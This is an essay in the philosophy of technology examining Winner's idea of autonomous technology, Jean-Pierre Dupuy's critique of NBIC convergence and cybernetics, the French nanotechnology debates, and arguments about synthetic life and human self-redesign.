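The American political theorist Langdon Winner tried to keep what was sound in Ellul without the mysterious force. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) traces his interest in the subject to Berkeley in 1964, where he heard a student speaker call on the crowd to put their bodies "upon the gears" of the university machine. He took from Ellul and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan the observation that technologies surround people so completely that nobody notices them. He also recognized the problem of defining technology. An American dictionary of 1909 defined it as the science of the industrial arts, while its 1961 successor defined it as all the means by which a people provides itself with material goods. He reports that social scientists cite Ellul's even wider concept as a warning against leaving terms undefined.

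Winner breaks autonomy down into processes that one can look for separately. One is drift, in which the unintended effects of large innovations accumulate until a society reaches a state that no one chose. Another is the technological imperative, in the modest sense that a complicated technology works only if its surroundings meet certain conditions. People who want cars, for example, must also supply roads, fuel, licences and traffic police. A third is "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. For instance, an agency set up to build dams runs out of suitable rivers and begins to find reasons for damming less suitable ones. It lobbies the politicians who are supposed to supervise it and encourages the demand that it exists to meet.

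Winner's idea of reverse adaptation is the best available reply to the objection that efficiency means nothing until someone sets a goal. Winner can accept the objection, but he adds that the people who set the goals often work for the organisation that owns the means, so in practice the goals are adapted to the means. This happens through budgets, careers and lobbying, which researchers can document. It happens more in some organisations than in others, and researchers could find that it is absent. Winner's version improves on Ellul's, but it covers particular large systems and does not show that the same holds for modern life as a whole, which was Ellul's subject.

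This view also makes room for politics again. Winner compares technologies to legislation, because a highway or a power grid settles how people will live for decades, much as a law does, though usually without a debate. If so, citizens can demand that debate before the technology is built. For systems that already exist, he suggests an experiment that he describes as Luddism used as a method of inquiry. A community would deliberately disconnect a technology for a time to learn what it had come to depend on and whether it wanted the technology back. Ellul would probably have approved of the motive but objected that only a very well-organised community could do it.

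## Dupuy on the metaphysics behind converging technologies

Winner attributed technological drift to the habits of organisations that already own dams, roads and power grids. Jean-Pierre Dupuy starts earlier, with what researchers believe before they build anything. His main case is the NBIC programme, the American plan to merge nanotechnology with biology, computing and cognitive science. He argues that the plan rests on a picture of nature and mind that its promoters have never examined. He also argues that people who work from this picture will come to want machines that nobody controls, which would make the hope of transcendence one cause of the loss of control.

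### The 2002 report

On 3 and 4 December 2001 the US Department of Commerce and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, held a workshop in Washington on combining the four fields. The papers appeared in June 2002 as a 482-page volume, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Its editors were Mihail Roco, an engineer who led the federal nanotechnology programme, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion.

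Goffi (2012) sets out their reasoning, which depends on scale, in *Nanotechnologies, nano-luddisme, néo-luddisme*. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a strand of DNA is about two nanometres wide. Genes, circuits and nerve cells all consist of parts of roughly this size, so tools that work at this scale should be able to combine them. The report describes the division of labour in a four-line verse, in which cognitive scientists think of something, "the Nano people can build it", the biologists implement it, and the information technologists "monitor and control it".

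In the French engineering journal *Annales des Mines*, Dupuy (2004) lists the promises made for converging technologies: world peace, inexhaustible energy, an end to worries about the environment and the removal of language barriers. Roco and Bainbridge also thought that humanity might come to work like a single brain. They did set limits, which Dupuy mentions only in a footnote to a later article. Goffi quotes their insistence on preserving human identity and dignity, and their assurance that human beings would keep ultimate control.

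### Metaphysics in Popper's sense

Dupuy takes his main tool, the idea of a *metaphysical research programme*, from Karl Popper. Popper made refutability the mark of science, but he did not think that everything else was nonsense. He used the term for the general assumptions about the world that guide a line of research, although no experiment can test them. For example, nobody could test the atomist idea that everything consists of tiny particles for some two thousand years, but it guided the kind of explanation people looked for. People can still criticise such assumptions by asking whether they are consistent and whether they solve their problem better than rivals do.

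In *Living with Uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) argue that the philosopher should bring hidden metaphysical assumptions into view and then criticise them. They warn that researchers who deny having any metaphysics only hide it, and that a hidden metaphysics is likely to be bad or inconsistent.

Dupuy needs this notion because scale is a poor reason for treating the four fields as one. The science writer Philip Ball objected in 2003 that chemists have been manipulating matter at the atomic scale for two centuries, that nanotechnology is not really a discipline, and that its ethical problems are the same as those of other fields. Dupuy replied in *Les défis éthiques des nanotechnologies* (2006) that the convergence does have a unity, which lies in its metaphysics.

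Dupuy reduces this metaphysics to two watchwords: researchers should return the mind to its place in nature, and they should do so by treating both mind and nature as machines. He compares this to the Swiss clown Grock, who found his stool too far from the piano and dragged the piano over to the stool. Dupuy thinks promoters of NBIC likewise claim to bring the mind closer to nature when they have really redescribed nature as a product of the mind. He quotes the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who describes the earliest living things as "genetic algorithms" lurching about the planet, although genetic algorithms are computer programs that engineers invented in the twentieth century. Once people describe life this way, it seems natural to ask whether a competent designer could improve on it.

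### The argument in steps

Put together from several of his articles, Dupuy's argument runs as follows:

1. Every line of research rests on assumptions about the world that nobody can test.
2. The assumption that unites NBIC is that nature, life and mind are artefacts, or at least work like artefacts. The nanometre scale does not unite the four fields.
3. This assumption comes from cybernetics.
4. Cybernetics had two incompatible aims. One was to control things, and the other was to build systems that organise themselves and grow more complex.
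5. An engineer who wants a system of the second kind must want it to do things that he did not foresee.
6. Therefore the people who pursue NBIC convergence will lose control of what they make, and will do so on purpose.

Every line of research begins from some untested assumptions, but saying that research "rests on" an idea can mean either that the idea inspired it or that the research would fail without it. Isaac Newton connected absolute space with the presence of God, yet engineers who don't share that belief use his mechanics every day. A chemist can make carbon nanotubes without any view about whether the mind is a machine. Dupuy's history of cybernetics can show where a set of ideas came from, but his argument also requires that at least some of today's laboratories need those ideas, which is a separate question.

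### Wiener and von Neumann

In *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, an essay for Metanexus, Dupuy assigns the two aims to two mathematicians, control to Norbert Wiener and complexity to John von Neumann. Wiener named the field after the Greek word for a steersman. Its central device was negative feedback, in which a machine measures how far it is from its target and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does. Wiener is a slightly awkward symbol of mastery, since in 1947 he publicly refused to help with guided missiles, and in 1960 he warned that machines might act too fast for people to stop them.

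Dupuy traces the NBIC programme to a 1948 lecture by von Neumann at the California Institute of Technology. Most histories of nanotechnology begin instead with a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, who saw nothing in the laws of physics that would prevent people from placing atoms one by one.

Von Neumann started from a 1943 result by the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. They had imagined a simplified nerve cell that either fires or stays silent, and showed that a network of such cells can carry out any behaviour that one can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. This seemed to the cyberneticians to open the way to mechanising the mind, since they would only have to specify each thing it does and then design the network.

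Von Neumann accepted the result but doubted that anyone could always meet its condition. One can spell out what counts as recognising a triangle, whatever its size, position or thickness of line. But this is a tiny part of a general ability to see that one thing looks like another, and nobody knows how to spell out that ability. Von Neumann suspected that the simplest description of it might be a description of the network that produces it. The 1943 result would then still be true, but useless to an engineer who wanted to specify the behaviour before building the network.

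Von Neumann then described how machines could build machines without each generation being simpler than the last, even though a machine tool is normally more complicated than the parts it makes. His machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a coded instruction describes, and a copier, which duplicates the instruction. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the duplicate into the new machine. If the instruction describes all three parts, the machine will produce another like itself, which can do the same. A change in the instruction will pass to the offspring, much as a mutation does, and some changes will make the offspring more complex than the parent.

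Von Neumann conjectured that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can produce only simpler machines, while those above it can produce machines at least as complex as themselves. Dupuy and Grinbaum add that he supposed this to be the same threshold at which an object's structure becomes simpler to describe than its behaviour. Anyone who builds a machine above that threshold would therefore have to run it to find out what it does. Von Neumann expected such builders to feel as helpless before their creations as people do before complex natural phenomena.

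Dupuy thinks this reverses the usual order of engineering. Engineers normally decide what a thing should do, then design a structure that does it, a method they call top-down. In the bottom-up method, they take a complex structure, perhaps one borrowed from living nature, and explore what it can do. Dupuy concludes that engineers who work this way will measure their success by how much their creations surprise them, and that human beings will lose control of what they have made "neither by error nor terror" but by design.

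Dupuy's argument from cybernetics differs from Ellul's view because it requires people who want to be surprised. Ellul thought technique could escape control without anyone wanting it to, because its growth follows from countless choices of the more efficient method. Dupuy also describes a collective, anonymous rush in which technology alone seems able to contain the unwanted effects of technology, which is very close to Ellul's idea of self-augmentation.

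### Do engineers want to be surprised?

Von Neumann's own machine is a poor example of surprise because it does exactly what its instruction describes. In later work he specified the parts of such a machine in great detail. Self-reproduction is therefore compatible with predictability, at least as long as nothing changes the instruction. He left the part of his reasoning that implies surprise as a conjecture.

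One of Dupuy's favourite cases also counts against his argument. In November 2003 researchers in Israel built transistors from carbon nanotubes, using DNA as a template. One of them said that they had brought biology "to self-assemble an electronic device in a test tube". Since a thing assembles itself and nobody else can self-assemble it, Dupuy took the phrase as a slip that revealed the ambition to harness life's powers of self-organisation. Perhaps it was, but the researchers used DNA because it determined where the nanotubes would sit, and the transistor would have failed if the tubes had settled somewhere unexpected.

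Synthetic biology is a harder case. Dupuy expected that scientists would soon make an organism with an artificial genome, and in 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute did so. They copied the known genome of a bacterium almost letter for letter, and a single missing letter in an essential gene delayed them for weeks. The work succeeded when the cell followed the plan. In 2016 researchers at the same institute produced a bacterium with only 473 genes and did not know what 149 of them did. This is the situation von Neumann foresaw, in which the builder knows the structure without understanding what it does. But the biologists treated the 149 genes as a gap in their knowledge and worked to fill it.

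Dupuy's argument is stronger when applied to genetic algorithms. An engineer starts with a population of random designs, keeps those that do best on some test, varies and recombines them, and repeats the process many times. The result may work extremely well even though nobody understands why. NASA used this method to design a small antenna, shaped like a bent paper clip, for three satellites it launched in 2006. Machine learning has since made it very common to build something that works for unknown reasons.

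The NASA engineers, however, had chosen the test and checked the antenna before launching it. Its design surprised them, but they still controlled its purpose. Dupuy's argument for a loss of control requires a system that keeps changing after it leaves the laboratory, with its surroundings determining which versions survive. That danger is real for anything that reproduces and mutates. But Dupuy and Grinbaum concede that most existing nanotechnology consists of new materials, whose problems concern toxicity, and that self-replicating machinery may never arrive. Their argument therefore supports a warning about one kind of project within the convergence, but does not show that the whole programme aims at non-mastery.

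Dupuy also has little evidence about what engineers want. The clearest statement he quotes is Kevin Kelly's, that "the power of a technology is proportional to its inherent out-of-controlness". Dupuy introduces Kelly as an applied physicist, but Kelly is a journalist and was the founding executive editor of *Wired*. The verse in the NSF report, by contrast, ends with people who monitor and control the result. Dupuy could fairly answer that this is the contradiction he has in mind, since the same programme promises control and pursues systems that resist it. But this answer leaves open which aim prevails when engineers have to choose, and in the cases of the transistor and the synthetic bacterium, control prevailed.

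### Cybernetics as antihumanism

Dupuy's history of cybernetics is also a reply to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger used "metaphysics" to mean the search for an ultimate foundation on which everything else depends. In his account, older thinkers had found this foundation in God, and modern ones since Descartes had put the human subject in God's place, so that everything else became material for human purposes. On this view, science and technology fulfil humanism rather than threaten it, and cybernetics, the science of calculating in order to govern, was its highest point.

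Dupuy points out a difficulty with the view that cybernetics was the triumph of the human subject. From the 1950s, French thinkers who had learned from Heidegger to distrust the subject used cybernetics to do away with it. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss looked for thinking that goes on in linguistic structures without any thinker. The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan translated Freud's idea that people are driven to repeat their failures as an "automatism", which replaced a hidden wish with a senseless mechanism.

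In the Metanexus essay, Dupuy concludes that cybernetics both raised and lowered the human mind, which he compares to the two ends of a seesaw. The mind rises as the builder of the model, because it gains the power to alter and even manufacture minds, but as the thing modeled it sinks to the level of an object that anyone may reshape. Dupuy calls the result antihumanist because the cyberneticians were less interested in raising machines to the level of people than in showing that people had always been machines.

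This matters for ethics, he thinks, because someone has to decide what to do with the new power. The decision requires will, conscience and a sense of what is worth wanting, and the mechanical picture treats all of these as mere appearances. So the same ambition that gives people more to decide leaves them with less to decide it by. He says that this makes him profoundly pessimistic. (The shame at having been born instead of made, which Dupuy takes from the philosopher Günther Anders, is the emotional side of the same paradox.)

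Dupuy describes a real tension, but it is a contradiction only if explaining a thought mechanically shows that the thought is an illusion. Many philosophers who believe that the mind is a mechanism deny this. A pocket calculator is a mechanism, and its answers are still right or wrong. A psychiatrist may explain a patient's depression by brain chemistry and still ask for the patient's consent to treatment. Dupuy's objection does apply to those who say that meaning and choice are unreal but also recommend that humanity choose its own future. He would need to show that the promoters of NBIC commonly say both.

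### Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics

The German philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann attacked a habit he found among both friends and enemies of the new technologies. A writer begins a sentence by supposing that some remarkable device might become possible, and ends it by discussing the consequences as though the device were on its way. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) argues that this wastes ethical concern, which is scarce, and draws attention away from technologies that already affect people. One neglected example he gives is deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain relieve tremor or severe depression at the flick of a switch and can also alter a patient's mood.

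Nordmann illustrates the habit with a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The rate had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, so the participants calculated that it might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann thought nothing justified extending the curve. The participants were right about the direction but too optimistic about the date. In 2023 two American groups reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of ordinary conversation. Nordmann can still point out that these implants detect attempts to move the mouth and throat rather than read thoughts.

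Another of his examples has aged worse. He criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for arguing in 2006 that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level machine intelligence within fifty years. Twenty years later, AI systems do original work in mathematics, and governments negotiate about them. People who considered this possibility in 2006 were not wasting a scarce resource. Nordmann's rule would prevent much needless worry, but it would also delay preparation for some real developments.

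Nordmann exempts much of Dupuy's work from this criticism. He cites with approval Dupuy's attack on the idea of the self as an algorithm, and he thinks philosophers should examine the assumptions behind research that is already funded. If some biologists today regard a cell as a factory with broken machinery, one can object to that view without predicting anything about immortality. Nordmann's criticism applies only to Dupuy's predictions, such as his claim that a science which denies the difference between living and non-living things will prove capable of violence as horrifying as suicide attacks. Dupuy offers an analogy for this prediction but hardly any evidence.

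### A label for raising money

A more damaging possibility is that NBIC has no metaphysics because it is not really a research programme. Ball hinted at this when he complained that funding agencies talk about nanotechnology as if it were one thing. In *Knots and Strands*, Nordmann (2007) calls it a common label for very different projects, and most of the people who group the projects under that label, he observes, do not work in laboratories. They are advocates, policymakers, scientists seeking funds, philosophers and ethicists. He says that promoters invited the ethicists early, on the principle that anything with a social impact must be real. On this account, Dupuy, as a philosopher writing about NBIC, helped create the unity he attributes to it.

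Goffi similarly objects that Dupuy attributes to the whole field a wish to become God that only some transhumanists hold. Bainbridge is one of them. According to Dupuy, he looks forward to people becoming immortal by transferring the contents of their brains to computers, and he has called for secret societies to overcome the resistance of the churches. But one editor's beliefs are weak evidence of what the contributors to a long report believe, let alone thousands of chemists. Goffi still has concerns about the report. Roco and Bainbridge expected that wholly new ethical principles might govern the areas of radical advance, which Goffi thinks makes it hard to describe the technologies as neutral tools that wise leaders could direct.

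Dupuy replies that ideas affect the world whether or not anyone builds the devices. He bases this on a remark by the philosopher Hannah Arendt about the launch of Sputnik in 1957. An American newspaper greeted the satellite as a first step towards escape from imprisonment on earth, and Arendt noted that people had been dreaming of this for decades in science fiction. For Dupuy, such a dream guides what engineers try to build and also directly changes how people regard their own condition. He therefore thinks ethical assessment should cover the talk about techniques as well as the techniques. This is why he readily quotes popular writers, since he says frivolous books feed the scientific imagination as much as serious ones.

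Dupuy has at least one good piece of evidence. In 2002 Michel Lannoo, a physicist who directed physical sciences and mathematics at France's national research centre, said that Eric Drexler had greatly influenced him. Drexler, an American engineer, had popularised the idea of tiny machines that would assemble anything atom by atom and copy themselves. Lannoo had bought twenty-five copies of one of Drexler's books so that everyone in his laboratory could read it. Yet other French promoters of nanotechnology were by then dismissing Drexler as a crank. Dupuy accuses scientists of using a double language, calling their work revolutionary when they want money and perfectly ordinary when critics ask about risks.

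Lannoo's purchase shows that a popular book reached a serious laboratory. Dupuy's causal claim also requires that Lannoo's colleagues then worked on different things, and the purchase is not evidence of that. A historian could test this by comparing what laboratories proposed before and after such books became fashionable, but might find that researchers had merely added the fashionable words to existing projects. The second effect, on how people see themselves, is easier to believe because it doesn't depend on a device that works, but Dupuy offers no measure of it either.

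Dupuy's more lasting point is that ordinary risk analysis cannot assess the "change of civilisation" the report announced. To speak of a risk, he says, one must be able to identify a harm, give it some likelihood, and measure it by the preferences of the people it would affect. The change meets none of these requirements. Nobody knows whether to count it as a gain or a loss, and it would alter the values by which people would judge it. Another of his arguments, which does not depend on Drexler's machines, starts from the biophysicist Henri Atlan's view that mechanical models of life are false but give people great power over living things. If technologies based on such models succeed, Dupuy says, people will take the success as proof of the models and will no longer be able to see what the models leave out.

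### The bioartificial liver

Guchet and Legallais (2019), in *Nanotechnology and Bioartificial Liver Engineering*, provide a further test by examining a French laboratory project that combines biology, computing and nanoscale work. Its researchers hope to make a liver that treats a patient's blood outside the body, another that surgeons can transplant, and a miniature one on a chip for testing drugs. They grow clusters of liver cells, blood vessels and bile ducts separately, then combine them in a scaffold with the help of computer models.

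Engineers in this field gradually learned how much they could not replace, so their work fits Dupuy's picture of the body as a machine with spare parts less well than it first appears to. In 1956 doctors adapted kidney dialysis to treat liver failure, assuming that they mainly had to remove toxins from the blood. But the liver also makes proteins, stores substances and transforms them, so some researchers connected patients to animal livers, and from the 1970s others put living liver cells into artificial devices. Those cells work properly only with the right blood flow, oxygen supply and contact with neighbouring cells. When Guchet and Legallais wrote, no existing device could drain bile, which a working liver must do.

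They conclude that nanotechnology gave these engineers convenient tools but no new concepts, and that the work requires patience with materials that often don't behave as intended. They suspect that many engineers would not recognise themselves in the NSF report's vision. They fault that vision for promising unlimited control, whereas Dupuy faults it for giving control up. The report contains support for both criticisms, which is some evidence for Dupuy's claim that it is inconsistent.

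One project is enough to show that people can carry out convergent research without believing that they can remake all of nature, though not that such modest engineering is typical. Dupuy could say that the liver's builders have a metaphysics too, perhaps one in which living material has its own requirements that engineers must meet. If so, the convergence does not depend on the metaphysics he attacks, and researchers could give that up and still build the liver.

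### The dispute in Brussels, Paris and Grenoble

The European Commission answered the Americans in 2004 with a report by an expert group whose rapporteur was Nordmann, so he is a party to the dispute as well as an observer of it. He says the Americans wanted new technology in order to realise human potential, while the Europeans wanted social innovation in order to realise the potential of technology. The group proposed that the public first choose goals, such as clean water or an active old age, and that researchers then combine whatever fields would help. It favoured engineering *for* the mind and body over engineering *of* them. On this view, convergence is a policy that people may or may not adopt, and it has no direction of its own.

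Dupuy and Françoise Roure, an economist and senior official, wrote a report for two French state advisory bodies on the ethics and industrial prospects of nanotechnology, published in November 2004. His recommendations that year were milder than his philosophy would suggest. In the *Annales des Mines* article he called a moratorium on research naive, because the forces at work would overwhelm it, and said that the best one could hope for was to study the technology's effects continuously as it developed. He also wanted scientists to learn the history and philosophy of their subject in their training. Ellul would have recognised the pessimism about politics, though he might have asked what such studies could achieve if nobody had the power to act on them.

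Others rejected this kind of accompaniment. Grenoble was the centre of French nanotechnology, and public authorities there were building Minatec, a large research campus that opened in 2006. A small local group called Pièces et main d'œuvre ("parts and labour") campaigned against it. The group saw nanotechnology as a means of surveillance and military power. It regarded ethics committees and public consultations as ways of getting people to accept decisions already made, and its slogan was *participer, c'est accepter*, "to take part is to accept".

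Goffi saw this kind of opposition first-hand in October 2004, when people who described themselves simply as citizens interrupted a conference on technology in Grenoble to hand out pamphlets. They left fairly soon, once they had established that the meeting was not meant to promote nanotechnology. Goffi finds reasonable arguments in such writings, for example about inhaled nanotubes and radio tags that track people, alongside polemical talk of "necrotechnologies" and human livestock. If these opponents have a metaphysical programme of their own, he says, it is the old criticism of industrial society.

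The confrontation peaked during seventeen public meetings that the national commission for public debate organised across France, at the government's request, between October 2009 and February 2010. Protesters disrupted many of them. In Grenoble, on 1 December 2009, they made so much noise that the organisers abandoned the meeting, and the commission later held some of its discussions behind closed doors or online. Pièces et main d'œuvre had a strong argument that the debate came too late, since Minatec had been open for three years before anyone asked the public about nanotechnology. But the protesters also prevented other citizens from speaking, including some who shared their fears, and the officials and firms they distrusted carried on without a debate.

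The American programme faded more quietly. Roco and Bainbridge continued to promote it for some years, and wrote in *Progressive Convergence* that the four fields were already unifying rapidly. But Guchet and Legallais point out that when Roco reviewed ten years of American nanotechnology in 2011, he no longer mentioned human enhancement as the guiding aim. In 2016 the NSF made "convergence research" one of its ten big ideas for future investment, but it used the term to mean little more than bringing several disciplines together on a difficult problem, without most of the metaphysics that Dupuy had found in it.

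Since 2013, French law has required companies that make, import or distribute nanomaterials in France to declare the quantities and uses to the government each year. The register helps officials trace substances that may prove toxic, but Dupuy thought toxicity had already received too much of the attention.

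## Dupuy's objection to remaking the human condition

Dupuy's criticism of the NBIC programme leads to the older question of what would be wrong with human beings redesigning themselves if they could do so safely. Dupuy accepts that people have always moved the boundary between what is given and what they make, but he objects to the ambition of leaving nothing given. He bases this objection on the human condition rather than human nature, because a nature would be a fixed essence, and he agrees with Hannah Arendt that only a god could know whether human beings have one. The human condition, for him, includes made things as well as given ones. Language, cities and medicine are human work, yet they shape every newcomer as firmly as the climate does.

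### Arendt, Anders and Sartre

Dupuy found this ambition described in the opening pages of Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958). She wrote that the future man whom scientists promised within a century seemed to rebel against existence as "a free gift from nowhere (secularly speaking)" and to want to exchange it for something he had made himself. Unlike a believer, who can thank God for life, Arendt's secular reader has nobody to thank for the gift. She was thinking of attempts to make life in a test tube and to extend the human lifespan. She held that whether to use science in this way was a political question, which scientists could not settle as scientists.

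In the Metanexus essay, Dupuy argues that the revolt against birth goes deeper than the revolt against death. It is stranger to resent having been born for no reason than to want to live longer, as most people do. Dupuy cites Günther Anders, Arendt's first husband, who named this feeling "Promethean shame" in 1956. Anders described a friend who lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back at an exhibition of machines in California. The friend was ashamed of being clumsy and undesigned among machines that had been designed to be precise.

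Dupuy finds in Jean-Paul Sartre a reason to think that the revolt must fail. For Sartre, a person, unlike a stone, is always reaching towards a future and is never finished, and this is what he calls freedom. But nobody chose to be free, and a free being would like to remove this limit on its freedom by becoming its own foundation. If it succeeded, it would have nothing left to become, and so it would be a thing. Dupuy concludes that a truly self-made man "would paradoxically have lost his freedom".

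This may be true of a being that is the entire cause of itself, but no technology promises that. Someone who takes a drug to improve her memory still did not choose to exist and still has to decide what to do tomorrow. The argument fits genetic engineering even less well, because the designer and the person designed are different people. A child whose genes have been edited did not choose them any more than other children chose theirs, although someone else chose some of them. Dupuy's reliance on Sartre is also awkward. Sartre held that man is only what he makes of himself, and Dupuy sees a direct line from that idea to the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hopes to live for ever.

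### The golem's advice

Promoters of new technologies often assume that their critics want to forbid "playing God". Dupuy (2005), in *The Ethics of Technology before the Apocalypse*, replies that this confuses the Bible with Greek myth. The Greek gods are jealous and send Nemesis to punish human pride, but the Bible presents man as a co-creator of the world. Dupuy cites Henri Atlan, a biophysicist and Talmudic scholar, who finds that the Jewish literature on the golem, an artificial man, does not at first condemn the golem's maker, whereas the Faust legend condemns Faust. On Atlan's reading, people imitate God and become fully human by making things.

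Dupuy likes to retell a thirteenth-century tale that he heard from Atlan. After long progress in holiness and learning, the prophet Jeremiah makes a golem, and his success proves that he has understood the laws of creation. The golem, which can talk, asks Jeremiah whether he realises what confusion he has caused, since from now on nobody who meets a man or woman will know whether God or Jeremiah made them. Jeremiah had not thought of that and asks what he should do. The golem tells him to unmake it, and he does. Atlan draws the moral that people should seek the knowledge that would let them create a man, but not use it.

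The tale suits Dupuy because something goes wrong in it although nobody has sinned, but it suits him less in other ways. Jeremiah had to make a golem to be sure that he knew how, so the advice to refrain comes too late for the first one. He could also undo what he had done, which is impossible once an organism has spread or a child has grown up. And the golem sees the moral problem before its maker does. If a manufactured being can give sound moral advice, then being manufactured does not prevent anyone from being a responsible subject.

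### "God has competition"

For Dupuy, the modern counterpart to the golem is synthetic biology, the attempt to build organisms or their parts to order. In early June 2007 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, announced that "for the first time, God has competition". It had found a patent application in which the J. Craig Venter Institute claimed a set of essential bacterial genes and a free-living organism made with them. In its release, *Patenting Pandora's Bug*, the group named the organism Synthia but conceded that the researchers had probably not produced a working organism when they applied. Ball (2007), in *The patent threat to designer biology*, confirmed that Synthia did not yet exist.

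Dupuy knew the announcement was mistaken, but he connected it with the wrong experiment. He thought ETC had misread the institute's transfer of a complete genome from one species of bacterium into another, which converted the second species into the first. JCVI (2007) did not announce that work until 28 June, about three weeks after the slogan. The genome was natural, so even then nobody had made life from scratch.

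Dupuy worries less about scientists who claim to rival God than about those who say that nothing remarkable is happening. His example is the draft of an editorial for *Nature*, *What is life?*, in which Ball (2007) reported that many researchers thought it more or less meaningless to speak of "creating life", because life is not a precise scientific concept. For instance, the smallest set of genes a bacterium needs depends on its surroundings, since a bacterium in a rich broth has less to make for itself. Ball hoped that seeing life as a matter of degree would also weaken the belief that a spark suddenly animates a fertilised egg. Dupuy calls such modesty the height of pride. He thinks the moral problem is that it takes the meaning out of the distinction between the living and the non-living, which people have always used to find their way in the world.

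Etxeberria and Ruiz-Mirazo (2009) share part of Dupuy's concern. They accept that there are intermediate steps between non-life and life, but warn that if the wish to build living things leads people to deny any difference, the scientific question of what life is could become meaningless. Ball's view does not require that denial. People can tell noon from midnight even though dusk has no exact beginning. A living cat still differs from a dead one even though, as Dupuy correctly observes, it makes no sense at the scale of nanotechnology to call a DNA molecule alive.

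Dupuy also tends to treat the distinction between living and non-living as the same as the distinction between given and made, but a manufactured cell could be fully alive. According to *Analysis of the intrinsic value of life*, the philosopher Lewis Coyne holds that synthetic organisms have a value of their own that machines lack, even though people make them for use. Someone who holds this view keeps the distinction between living and non-living that Dupuy wants to protect, but no longer thinks an organism's origin matters.

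One test of Dupuy's account came in July 2026, when Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their teams at the University of Minnesota presented SpudCell, which they had assembled from non-living chemicals. It grows, copies its genome and divides. Adamala told Henderson (2026), in *This synthetic cell is a ‘meaningful’ step towards building life from scratch*, that growth and replication need no "mysterious magical spark". On Dupuy's account, such a success should have made the question of whether SpudCell was alive seem empty. Instead people asked it at once, and Saey (2026) answered it in her headline, *No, the ‘first synthetic life’ isn’t alive*. Youmshajekian (2026), in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, explains that SpudCell needs a lot of outside help and breaks down after about five generations, possibly because of its ribosomes, the structures that make proteins.

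Dupuy could answer that people still ask the question but mean something different by it, since "alive" now means passing a list of performance tests, as a machine might. Some researchers do talk this way. One synthetic biologist interviewed for *What is (synthetic) life?* described a metabolic network as "twenty percent of life".

### Object and subject at once

If "playing God" is not the problem, the limits on what people may do to themselves have to come from somewhere else. Dupuy agrees with writers such as Max Weber that Christianity itself helped to strip the world of sacred prohibitions, and that science then stripped nature of any moral authority. He therefore has no quarrel with the conclusion of *Some remarks on the argument appealing to nature against synthetic biology* that the line between natural and unnatural carries no moral weight. But every free society, he says, rests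 on limits that it sets for itself, even when it believes that they came from above. His argument about self-redesign combines this with the seesaw paradox that he found in cybernetics:

1. To redesign human beings, people must regard them as objects that can serve any purpose.
2. The more power people have over themselves, the more they need to limit its use.
3. Neither nature nor religion can now supply the limits, so people must set their own.
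4. To do so, they must regard themselves as responsible subjects who act for reasons.
5. Regarding themselves as objects undermines their view of themselves as subjects.
6. The project of redesign therefore weakens the capacity that people need to govern it.

In his *Annales des Mines* article, Dupuy puts the conclusion more starkly, saying that the limitless expansion of ethics ends in its negation. He is more cautious in the 2005 lecture, where he rejects technological determinism and says that people will always be free to limit themselves. He adds that everything happens as if people were the puppets of their own creations only beyond certain thresholds, but he does not say where those thresholds lie.

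The fifth step is the weakest. Like the seesaw paradox, it fails logically, because a mechanical explanation does not turn reasons into illusions. It might still describe what happens in practice, if people who think of one another as mechanisms gradually stop holding one another responsible. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that people can, for a while, treat almost anyone as a case to be managed, as a doctor does, but that nobody could live with others entirely in this way.

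Psychologists have tried to measure the effect. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that students who had read a passage calling free will an illusion cheated more on a test than other students. Dupuy would have expected this result, but most later attempts to repeat the experiment failed to find it. However, a few minutes' reading is a poor test of how people would change after living with the idea for a century.

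### Medicine already alters the given

The first step is also too strong, since medicine has long treated bodies as mechanisms without treating them as open to any purpose. Epidemiologists planning a vaccination campaign count people as susceptible, infected or immune, as if they were interchangeable. Yet vaccination has led to much public argument about consent and duties to others. France held a public consultation in 2016, then raised the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from three to eleven in 2018. People made that decision as responsible subjects, whether or not it was right. Dupuy can reasonably reply that vaccines only prompt the body's own defences and do not remake anyone, but he must then explain where altering the given turns into abolishing it.

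The cochlear implant shows how hard it would be to draw that line. The device turns sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. For children born deaf, it works best if implanted in the first years of life, so their parents have to decide. In the 1990s the French group Sourds en colère ("angry deaf people") demonstrated against it. Many deaf people who sign do not regard deafness as a defect, and they feared that the implant would deprive children of a language and a community. Dupuy's suspicion of technical descriptions applies here, because a hearing test does not measure what a child gains from signing. But the dispute led the French national ethics committee to recommend in 1994 that children with implants also learn sign language, which is the kind of limit Dupuy thinks people are losing the ability to set.

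Embryo editing comes closest to the attitude Dupuy fears. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, although doctors already had a reliable way to prevent their father from infecting them. He exposed the girls to unknown risks for the sake of an experiment. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Correcting a mutation that would kill a child in infancy would be different, because the aim would be to benefit the child.

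Dupuy uses a Greek myth to illustrate another worry about parents who choose their children's traits. Zeus takes the form of Amphitryon to spend a night with Amphitryon's wife, Alcmena. Every reason she has for loving her husband now applies equally to Zeus, yet it is her husband she loves. Dupuy fears that people who want to remake the world know only lists of characteristics, not the beings who have them. Parents who select from such a list may well be disappointed when their child does not match it. The myth also suggests a more hopeful outcome, in which they come to love the particular child they have.

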